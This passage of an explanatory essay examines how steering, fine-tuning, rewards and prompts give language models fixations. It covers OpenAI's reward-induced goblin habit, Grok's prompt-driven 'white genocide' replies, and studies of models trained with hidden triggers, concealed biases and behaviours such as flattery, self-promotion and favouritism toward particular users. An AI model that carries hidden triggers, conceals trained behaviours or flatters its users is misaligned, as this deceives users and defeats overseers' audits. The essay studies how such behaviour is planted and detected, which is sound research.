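The exception in Wang and colleagues' study, the task with a hidden trigger, complicates the idea that a constant push must ignore context. The model had to choose riskily when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safely otherwise. It got nearly 100% of new examples right when the researchers added a trained steering vector to the last token before the answer, even though the vector was the same with and without the trigger.

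The researchers think the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that attention brings in information favouring risk if the trigger is present and has nothing to bring in if it is absent. As a preliminary test, they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what each token attends to, in all layers from the steered one onwards, and the trigger stopped working. The model also failed to report that it had a trigger, so it hadn't generalized from the rule as it had in other tasks.

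A constant push can therefore produce conditional behaviour if it works through distinctions that the later layers already make. The crucial difference between training and a plain clamp is feedback. Wang and colleagues trained their vector on examples of both situations, with a penalty for the wrong choice in each. The bridge feature's direction came from an SAE trained to reconstruct the model's activity, and Anthropic then chose a value for the feature. Neither step penalized the model for mentioning the bridge in an unrelated answer, such as a recipe.

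Training can also instill skills that a single vector can't fully match. Dubiński and colleagues had a student learn, again from unrelated text, to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a function no model could have encountered before. On inputs like those in the teacher's training, the student accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs and the best steering vector for 39%. On inputs outside that range, the student accounted for 29% and the vector for only 11%, less than a straight-line formula did. In a letter-counting task, the student reached 59.8% accuracy and the vector 48.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in training, the student's accuracy was 11.1% and the vector's was 0%.

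A liking for owls is much simpler than either task. A preference that depends on prices, alternatives and other people's wishes might be closer to counting letters than to liking owls, but these experiments don't test that.

### Traces of narrow training in unrelated text

If narrow training adds a push in every context, the push should be visible even when the model processes text unrelated to that training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers had trained to have a false belief, a bad habit, a secret word or, in one case, a preference for cats.

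For each fine-tuned model, the researchers ran it and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activity over the first few tokens. They translated this average difference into words and also used it as a steering vector. For most models, between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the training subject. When they amplified the difference in the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

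To check that they weren't reading too much into the words, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent could also ask the model five questions, and it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. Agents that could only chat with the model did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results identified finer details in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the chat-only agents.

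These traces are much fainter than the effect of the bridge feature in Golden Gate Claude. The researchers had to amplify them before cats appeared in the joke, and the chat-only agents often missed them. A narrowly trained model may therefore be constantly pushed towards its subject, but too weakly for the subject to intrude obviously. It would be closer to the row in the invented example above where recipes mention the bridge 0.8% of the time.

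Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by favoring cake all the time, because the training includes no other text where this would raise the loss. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the trace with the original model's. As expected, this worsened predictions of the training texts. It improved predictions of ordinary text in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the fine-tuned activity had been making those predictions worse, but the result for a Gemma model was unclear.

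To weaken these traces, researchers mixed up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact. As few as 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agents on average no longer identified the subject. Training on ordinary text penalizes the model for representing cake all the time, even though the text contains no direct instruction about when to do so.

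Mixing in ordinary text also made the models absorb the false facts less well. This effect was worst in the smallest Llama model, where the traces dropped to the normal level with only 4,000 added samples. The experiments covered only false facts and three small models, so it is unknown how much ordinary text would remove the trace of a preference. But broad training, the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left few or no readable traces. Training probably resembles clamping most when the training data are all about one thing.

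### Adding a condition to steering

Researchers can also give steering some of the sensitivity to context that a clamp lacks. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often. Simply adding a "refusal" vector made them refuse everything, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. So they added a second vector that serves only to detect the kind of request:

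h′ = h + s α v

In this formula, h is the model's activity at a layer, v is the refusal vector and α its strength. The switch s is 1 if the request meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect prompts of both kinds. Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful ones, 90 for each of 45 categories, and paired each with a harmless instruction.
2. Run the model on all of them and find the direction c along which its activity differs most between the two groups.
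3. Search for the layer and the threshold θ that best separate the groups, and for whether harmful prompts fall above or below the threshold.
4. When the model is in use, measure how closely its activity lines up with c. If the result falls on the harmful side of θ, add the refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

The last step measures the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c. This equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, although Lee and colleagues also apply a function that compresses large values. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, and the model refused whenever the similarity was below that threshold.

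On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors, refusal rates changed as follows:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can behave differently in different contexts without any change to its weights. It still needs information about which contexts count, and here too that information came from labelled examples. They could reverse the rule by flipping the comparison, which made the model refuse harmless requests instead of harmful ones.

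The same method could in principle limit mentions of the bridge to questions about travel. It would work only as well as the model's internal activity separates travel from other subjects. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to a single subject, hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions, which overlap more with other topics. Their method also applies steering either fully or not at all, whereas a person might mention the bridge often in one setting and occasionally in another. Later methods are more flexible. For example, *IDEEA* (2026) chooses the steering direction based on the input.

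### Prompting, fine-tuning and SAE steering compared

*AxBench* is the most direct comparison of the methods that Anthropic contrasted in its announcement. It covers 500 concepts from a public catalogue of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, the researchers steered the models while they answered ten ordinary requests, trying 14 strengths. They used half of the requests to choose the best strength and the other half for scoring. The scores combine including the concept, following the instruction and fluency in the harmonic mean described earlier, so they run from 0 to 2:

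| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to the model's activity) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting beat the SAE feature in 94.5% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. This suggests that telling a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge works far better than amplifying the feature if the aim is a readable answer that mentions the bridge.

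The ranking is weaker evidence of a general difference between training and steering than it seems. ReFT-r1 also adds a fixed vector at test time, yet it scored more than three times as high as the SAE feature and came fairly close to LoRA. Its vector differs from the SAE feature mainly because it was trained on examples of the concept, so much of the SAE's disadvantage comes from how researchers found the direction. Training a vector doesn't guarantee a high score, however, since another trained vector in the same test scored just 0.026.

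*AxBench* also doesn't test whether a method can learn when a concept is relevant. The researchers discarded examples without the concept and trained the fine-tuned models only on answers that contained it. At test time, models scored higher for working the concept into answers to unrelated requests. In effect, the benchmark measures how smoothly each method inserts a concept where it isn't relevant, which is also what the fine-tuned models were trained to do.

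Part of the low SAE score came from poorly chosen features. Jørgensen and Hansen got close to LoRA's score on several sets of concepts by matching features with human-written tags. They attribute the improvement to how they selected and labelled features. The choice of strength is unlikely to explain it, because *AxBench* also reports choosing a strength for every concept.

Prompting remained ahead of SAE steering in their experiments too, and its scores also rose with the better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen don't find this surprising, since developers train these models to follow instructions. All of these scores are somewhat rough, because in some of their examples the judge model gave a zero for the concept to answers that mentioned a closely related topic or even the exact one.

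### Steering during training to keep a trait out

Researchers have also combined the two methods by steering a model while they train it. They steer it towards an unwanted trait to stop it from acquiring that trait from its data.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested it with an "evil" persona in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first computed a persona vector, which is the model's average activity over evil answers minus its average over answers that are the opposite. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, adding a fixed multiple of this vector at one layer throughout training, and took the vector away afterwards. A judge model scored the result for evil on a scale from 0 to 100:

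| Training data | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately evil | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Intensely evil | 91.7 | 33.3 |

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the usual explanation, in which the vector supplies a constant "dose" of the trait. The model can then fit the evil examples without changing its weights in that direction, so little of the trait remains once the vector is removed. This explanation would make sense if narrow training mostly learns a constant push, because the researchers would already be supplying that push.

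Grant and colleagues' measurements fit this only in part. If the vector merely replaced the change that training would otherwise make to the weights, it should make the evil examples easier to predict, but at strengths that protect the model it can make them harder. The vector seems to overshoot. Training steps on evil data normally push the model's activity further towards evil, but with the vector in place they push it the other way. This would explain why the method also reduced the trait in a model that already had it. After more training on intensely evil data, such a model scored 61 points lower on the trait with steering than without.

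The overshoot also explains only part of the defence, which weakened but didn't vanish when the researchers removed that part of the training signal. Still, the vector's direction clearly matters, because a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and a vector for sycophancy left 95%.

Steering during training is no more selective than steering afterwards. In one test, Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit they wanted the model to learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals. At the strength used above, this fell to 50.8%, and stronger steering almost completely blocked both the evil answers and the capitals.

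In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked for damage that ordinary tests would miss. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the strength of the protective vector in steps. General knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points for any model and trait. Hallucination fell, but stayed at 70% or more even at the highest strength.

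The models' compliance with harmful requests changed far more than the trait Tang and colleagues were trying to control. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of such requests fell from 61% to 22% in a Llama model and from 91.2% to 6.3% in the largest Qwen model. This welcome side effect may largely have undone damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models much more compliant. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and went in different directions on different safety tests. Each figure comes from a single training run.

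A related method removes a concept's directions from the model's activity during training instead of adding to them. Minder and colleagues tried it on their narrowly trained models, but it did little to remove the traces of that training.

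## Fixations that models acquired through training or instructions

Golden Gate Claude was a deliberate demonstration, but chatbots in ordinary use have also had fixations that nobody intended. The best-documented case is several ChatGPT models' habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward the company used in training.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

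The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

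These figures are relative, and OpenAI gives no starting rate. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, so if one answer in 10,000 had contained a goblin before the launch, about one in 3,600 would have contained one afterwards, and few users would have noticed. OpenAI's staff were not especially alarmed.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and this time the investigators found that creature words were especially common in the conversations of users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Choosing a personality added a system prompt to a user's conversations. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor and included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins.

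Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that the models had not simply picked up a fashion from the internet, because a fashion should have spread more evenly. That argument is weak by itself, because a playful prompt would bring out a fashionable joke more often than a sober prompt would.

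The stronger evidence comes from the reinforcement learning runs, in which a reward scores the model's answers. The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

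A reward with no bias for or against creatures should have favoured them in about half of the datasets. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was in points. But even a small advantage can matter when training repeats the comparison many times.

### Why the habit spread beyond one personality

The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain the third of all mentions that came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in answers with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

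A constant push toward goblins would raise their rate by about the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers that keep the 78-fold ratio, that a goblin appears in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 7,800 others. Multiplying the odds by five raises these rates to about 1 in 21 and 1 in 1,560. The second rate is still low, but it applies to 97.5% of the traffic. Narrow training can act as a constant bias, and the reward here scored only answers given with the Nerdy prompt, so it could not penalize goblins in other answers.

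This reading of the curves is an inference, because OpenAI reports no measurements of the models' internal activity. A cause that affected both conditions, such as shared training data, would also make the two rates rise together. OpenAI describes no comparison run without the reward, which would have shown how much of the habit the reward caused. The company says the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

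OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop that could have carried the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of these answers contain a creature word.
3. The model writes such words more often in its training answers.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model then writes the words more readily still.

Imitation alone would not keep the rate of goblin mentions rising, because a model fine-tuned on a random sample of its own answers would stay at roughly its old rate. For the rate to keep rising, either training must keep rewarding goblins or answers from one setting must be used as training examples for another. To continue the invented example, suppose one in ten training examples for ordinary chat came from Nerdy answers, with the Nerdy prompt removed. Goblins would then appear in about 1 in 900 examples, nearly nine times the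 previous rate in ordinary chat.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", which supports the fourth step, though OpenAI gives no number. Further checks identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as the same kind of tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Feedback probably affected Golden Gate Claude's answers too, since each mention of the bridge made another more likely. That effect ended with the conversation, whereas mentions of goblins in one model's answers could end up in the next model's training data.

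### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered out data containing them.

GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. The company never offered this model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy answers. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, which was in use when training rewarded it.

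Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

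Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn drawn in text characters. The result, shown in The Decoder, looks much more like a goblin. The model may have drawn a goblin instead of a unicorn, or it may have drawn a unicorn badly.

OpenAI does not seem to have published counts for the models after GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether removing the reward and filtering the data ended the habit, or whether a new instruction is hiding what remains.

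### How often users met a goblin

Gizmodo reports that some users complained of goblins appearing in "almost every conversation". LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, also found evidence of the trend in its traffic. But the LessWrong post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to reproduce the habit in short chats, where goblins rarely appeared.

The experimenter put several questions to five GPT models, ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the Codex prompt that bans goblins. The table shows how many of the ten answers mentioned one:

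| Question | System prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a creature that starts with G | None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Codex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Favourite word starting with G and ending with N | None | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| | Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What would you discuss about fantasy and adventure? | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
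| | Codex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, the model in which OpenAI's staff had noticed the goblins at once, produced none. The experimenter took the results as evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause, since a habit acquired that way should have appeared in these results. The experimenter leaned towards another explanation, that coding personas sometimes bring out a weak state.

OpenAI's account fits the larger body of data better, and the two sets of results are compatible. The three questions call for a single word or a topic, while the reward favoured creatures in playful metaphors. A goblin would also have been a relevant answer to each question, so the test did not measure whether goblins intrude on unrelated answers. Chance matters too, because if a goblin appeared in one answer in 20, ten separate answers would contain none about 60% of the time, while a conversation of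 20 answers would contain at least one about 64% of the time.

A comment under *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* supports the link with style. The commenter had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and later told it that they liked its goblins. After that, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn. The encouragement makes this frequency a poor estimate of the normal rate, but the comment shows how easily the habit appeared once a user asked for jokes.

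Another commenter suspected that there was no fixation. Engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, so whoever wrote the Codex instruction might have mistaken old slang for a quirk of the model. The slang may explain why creatures fitted so well into answers about code, but not why "goblin" became 2.75 times as common after one launch, or why a reward signal scored answers higher when they contained the word.

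The same experimenter asked the models to say in one word whether goblins were good or bad. GPT-5.2, which chose "goblin" as its favourite word in eight of ten tries, answered "bad" all ten times. GPT-5.5 also answered "bad" every time without a system prompt, but "good" every time with the Codex prompt, even though that prompt forbids the subject. Since a system prompt could reverse the answer, it is weak evidence of any lasting attitude toward goblins, and it did not correspond to how readily the models used the word.

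### Behaviours that researchers planted

Researchers have also trained odd habits into models on purpose, mostly to test ways of finding them. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training taught the model to hide these biases.

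*Diff Mining* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed this model's scores for possible next tokens. Forms of "chocolate" ranked 8th, 15th and 48th among the tokens most strongly associated with the training. The list also included "AI" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the beliefs.

The ranking suggests that training made "chocolate" more salient, but it does not count the recipes that contain chocolate. "AI" probably ranked high because all 52 beliefs concern AI reward models. The list may therefore reflect what the training texts discussed as much as what the model does when someone asks for a recipe.

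In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, can appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. A preference for Russia's geopolitical interests shows up in discussions of policy, and one group of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another group became increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

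Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the versions on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 from the set meant to demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 on general subjects to keep the model normal on most inputs. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour in a fictional AI system. All the versions then received training that discouraged them from admitting what they had learned.

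All 56 versions showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model, but the test used scenarios designed to bring it out, so it did not measure how often the behaviour appears unprompted. A rough substitute is how often an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could identify the behaviour by chatting with the model, which it did in 35.5% of its runs. The investigator could write its own system prompts, ask follow-up questions and make ten guesses at the end.

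The investigator's success varied widely by behaviour. It reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because the models displayed these in ordinary answers even though they rarely admitted to them. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. It found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one version trained on documents.

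Some investigations failed because the investigators didn't recognise the behaviour. When models became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on, investigators given summaries of the behaviour mistook it for sycophancy. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the behaviours appeared, but they do show that training can install a behaviour that is strong in the right circumstances and hard to notice otherwise.

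For example, the investigator rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues provided a tool that made the model write the user's messages too. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed what triggered the behaviour, and the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs with one version and 14 of 16 with another. The model had become prone to bringing up the trigger itself, but only in the user's messages, which it does not normally write.

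Planting a behaviour did little damage to the models' ability to follow instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three versions, which kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's performance across four tests. But the models sometimes digressed or invented facts, such as the number of parameters in the fictional system they were playing.

These models accidentally learned one habit from their training data, which may also be where some of the goblins came from. After finishing an answer, a model would sometimes write the user's next message. An automatic check found this in 20.3% of 11,060 transcripts, almost all from models that had learned by comparing good and bad answers. In those models' training data, an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been.

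Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and retrained the affected models. They tested the worst-affected model before and after retraining on 20 prompts, half of them from conversations that had triggered the fault. The share of responses with an invented user message fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms. The goblin case lacks a test like this, in which researchers remove the suspected cause, retrain the model and measure the change.

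Experiments on subliminal learning, such as those that pass on a liking for owls, are less informative about intrusion. Blank and colleagues asked directly about favourite animals, so an animal was a relevant answer. The closest thing to an intrusion was the "cozy cat coffee" in Minder and colleagues' experiment, which depended on amplification.

### Grok and "white genocide"

An instruction can produce a fixation without any training. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that the country's white minority is the target of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this went on for a few hours. In one case, Grok was replying to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's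 statistics.

The only count comes from *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025), which reports that Grok brought up white genocide in replies to "dozens of posts", some of them on unrelated subjects. Nobody has published the total number of posts Grok answered in those hours, so the rate can't be calculated.

xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the statement that 404 Media quotes, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not publish the wording of the instruction or name the person responsible.

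The timing fits this explanation, because changing a prompt or deleting it takes effect at once, while retraining a model takes much longer. But a company can also switch quickly between saved copies of a model, and xAI is the only source for this explanation. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

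xAI did not explain why an instruction about one political topic affected an answer about baseball. The prompt may have accompanied every post, so that South Africa was part of the input even when the user had not mentioned it. Or the instruction may have been worded too broadly, but only its text would show whether it was.

Grok began deleting the replies after a backlash. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish its system prompts, change how it reviews them and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI later posted the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This can help outsiders catch similar instructions, and the public learned of OpenAI's ban on goblins from a file on GitHub. However, publishing prompts would not have exposed the cause of the goblins, which was a reward.

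### The cases compared

The table below compares the four ways of producing a fixation, with the accidental user messages as a fifth case. A blank cell means there is no measurement or clear example.

| Case | How often the subject appeared | How well it fitted the answer | Fluency and other abilities | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp (Golden Gate Claude) | 14 of 15 replies in one transcript, where the user often raised it | Often badly, as with seawater in a pretzel recipe | Mostly fluent, but some answers were useless | Anthropic withdrew the model after about 24 hours |
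| Reward (goblins) | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1, from an unknown starting rate | As a metaphor, harmless once but tiresome when repeated | | Changes to rewards and data for later models, and an instruction for GPT-5.5; no later counts |
| Fine-tuning (planted behaviours) | | | 95.4% of instruction-following performance kept, in three versions | |
| Fine-tuning on faulty data (invented user messages) | 66.3% of responses to test prompts, in the worst model | | | Retraining on corrected data, down to 0.6% |
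| Prompt (Grok) | Dozens of replies in a few hours | Badly, as in the reply about baseball | | Within hours; xAI blamed a changed prompt |

The frequencies can't be ranked, because they count different things over different periods. The fixations differ most clearly in how well their subjects fitted the answers. A goblin in a metaphor can describe a software bug or a tax form, so the user can still get the answer they wanted. A bridge in a recipe replaces an ingredient or a step, and Grok's remarks about South Africa had nothing to do with baseball. This may be why the goblins lasted through several models, while the other two fixations were obvious within hours.

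A reward can also favour a habit because it fits the answer. The Nerdy reward scored whole answers, so an answer ruined by a mention of a creature would probably have scored lower, and training would have kept the mentions that suited their answers. Golden Gate Claude's mentions of the bridge went through no such selection.

GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins was also harder to undo than a clamp or a line in a prompt, because it was in the model's weights. The Codex instruction only discouraged the model from mentioning them. OpenAI has published a short command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

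## Whether an amplified concept is a valued one

Counts of bridges or goblins in a model's answers measure salience but not strength of preference, because the model may not have to give up anything it would otherwise have pursued to mention them. Several experiments since the demo have steered models and then given them choices, but none used the bridge concept.

### Counting mentions and pricing choices

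To measure salience, an experimenter asks questions unrelated to a concept and counts the answers that mention it. To measure preference strength, the experimenter offers a choice in which promoting the concept requires giving up something else the model pursues, then increases the amount given up until the model switches. The amount at which it switches measures how strongly the model prefers the concept.

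*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) combined versions of both measurements. The researchers gave Anthropic models three open invitations to talk about any topic, 100 times each, and noted the most common topics. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's own topics, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. The model first explored freely and later faced costs and rewards for its choices.

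Stated preferences and behaviour generally agreed, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. The design can't show whether salient topics are usually valued ones, because two of the three invitations were worded in terms of what the model would "most like" to talk about, which mixed salience with stated preference in the answers.

In a simpler game, Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, told Google's Gemma-2-9B to maximise its points by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number earning that many points. The model reliably picked 3 when the prompt didn't mention pain, but almost never did when picking 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain". It usually gave up at least one point to avoid the described pain, but the game can't show how many more it would have given up.

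Bianco and Shiller also steered the model along the difference between its average activity on pleasure prompts and on pain prompts. This changed the relative scores of "2" and "3", with the largest effect at layer 14 among the 16 layers they examined. Steering can therefore influence a choice that requires the model to give something up, although they didn't measure how steering changed the amount it would give up.

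### An active concept and a want

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why an active concept isn't necessarily something the system wants. A concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is an ingredient of propositions, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". Believing, wanting and fearing are attitudes that a system can take towards a proposition. Someone who knows only that a concept is active doesn't know which proposition it belongs to or what attitude the system takes towards that proposition. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against killing them.

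A person campaigning to save the bridge and a person campaigning to demolish it would both have it on their minds. Chalmers treats the clamped model's behaviour as evidence that researchers had found the concept of the bridge. He thinks it isn't obvious from published work that SAEs capture attitudes such as goals, although he allows that some features might.

Chalmers uses a less demanding notion of a goal, under which even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70. This avoids the objection some philosophers would raise, that a language model has no mind and so can't want anything. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 60, the heating runs all the time, just as it would if someone turned the dial up to 90. A person watching only the radiator can't tell a faulty reading from a new goal. The clamp looks more like the stuck sensor than the turned-up dial, since a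 high value on the bridge feature normally accompanies text about the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues claim that steering can change a model's preferences, but their bridge example doesn't support this because it involves no choice. Their paper is more careful about deception, where it distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The same caution should apply to the difference between knowing about a bridge and wanting one. Later experiments give the general claim better support, because they did change models' choices by steering.

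### Experiments that steer a model and then offer it a choice

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the model's activity on the stories. They also asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, for all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. From the answers they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

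They then steered half of the activities, adding an emotion's direction only on the tokens that named the activity. The "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores, the steered one would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The 212-point gain is large, but it is only a fifth of the gap between the scores for formatting tables and being trusted with something important.

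When researchers amplified the concept "hostile" while the model read an option, the model chose that option less often. This is directly relevant to the bridge because it shows that amplification can make a model either more or less likely to choose an option, depending on the concept. The experiment also measured only stated preferences, since the model named an activity without having to carry it out or give anything up.

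Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents preference itself. They distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. For example, a person can represent an ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a set of thousands, used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, and trained a probe (a simple formula applied to the model's activity) to predict the utilities. On topics left out of its training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.83 with the utilities, so it hadn't merely learned which topics the model prefers.

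To check whether the direction tracks the model's evaluation rather than the content of the task, the researchers gave the model an "evil" persona. The probe scored harmful tasks below harmless ones for the ordinary assistant and above them for the evil persona. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model that only encodes text, didn't reverse its ranking. The original probe's scores also rose for tasks about cheese when the prompt described the model as adoring cheese.

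Gilg and colleagues then added the preference direction on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. As they varied the steering strength from −6% to +6% of the residual stream's typical size, the model's chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model, the probe predicted choices even better, but steering along its direction did not change them by a comparable amount. A direction can apparently carry information about a model's preferences without controlling its choices, at least by this method.

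Neither experiment tests whether amplifying an ordinary concept creates a preference for whatever accompanies it. Berg and Kaiser (2026) come closer in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They introduced a model to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and had it write six short passages about each. While it processed one zone, they steered it along a valence direction, which runs from negative feelings such as dread to positive ones such as contentment. They then switched off the steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

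Models tended to choose the zone that had received positive steering. Steering had also made the passages more cheerful, which could explain the choice. So Berg and Kaiser had the model write everything unsteered, and steered it only while it reread the passages about one zone. The visible text was then the same in every condition, and only the cache (the intermediate results a model stores for earlier tokens) differed. In five of the seven models, the choice still shifted in proportion to the steering.

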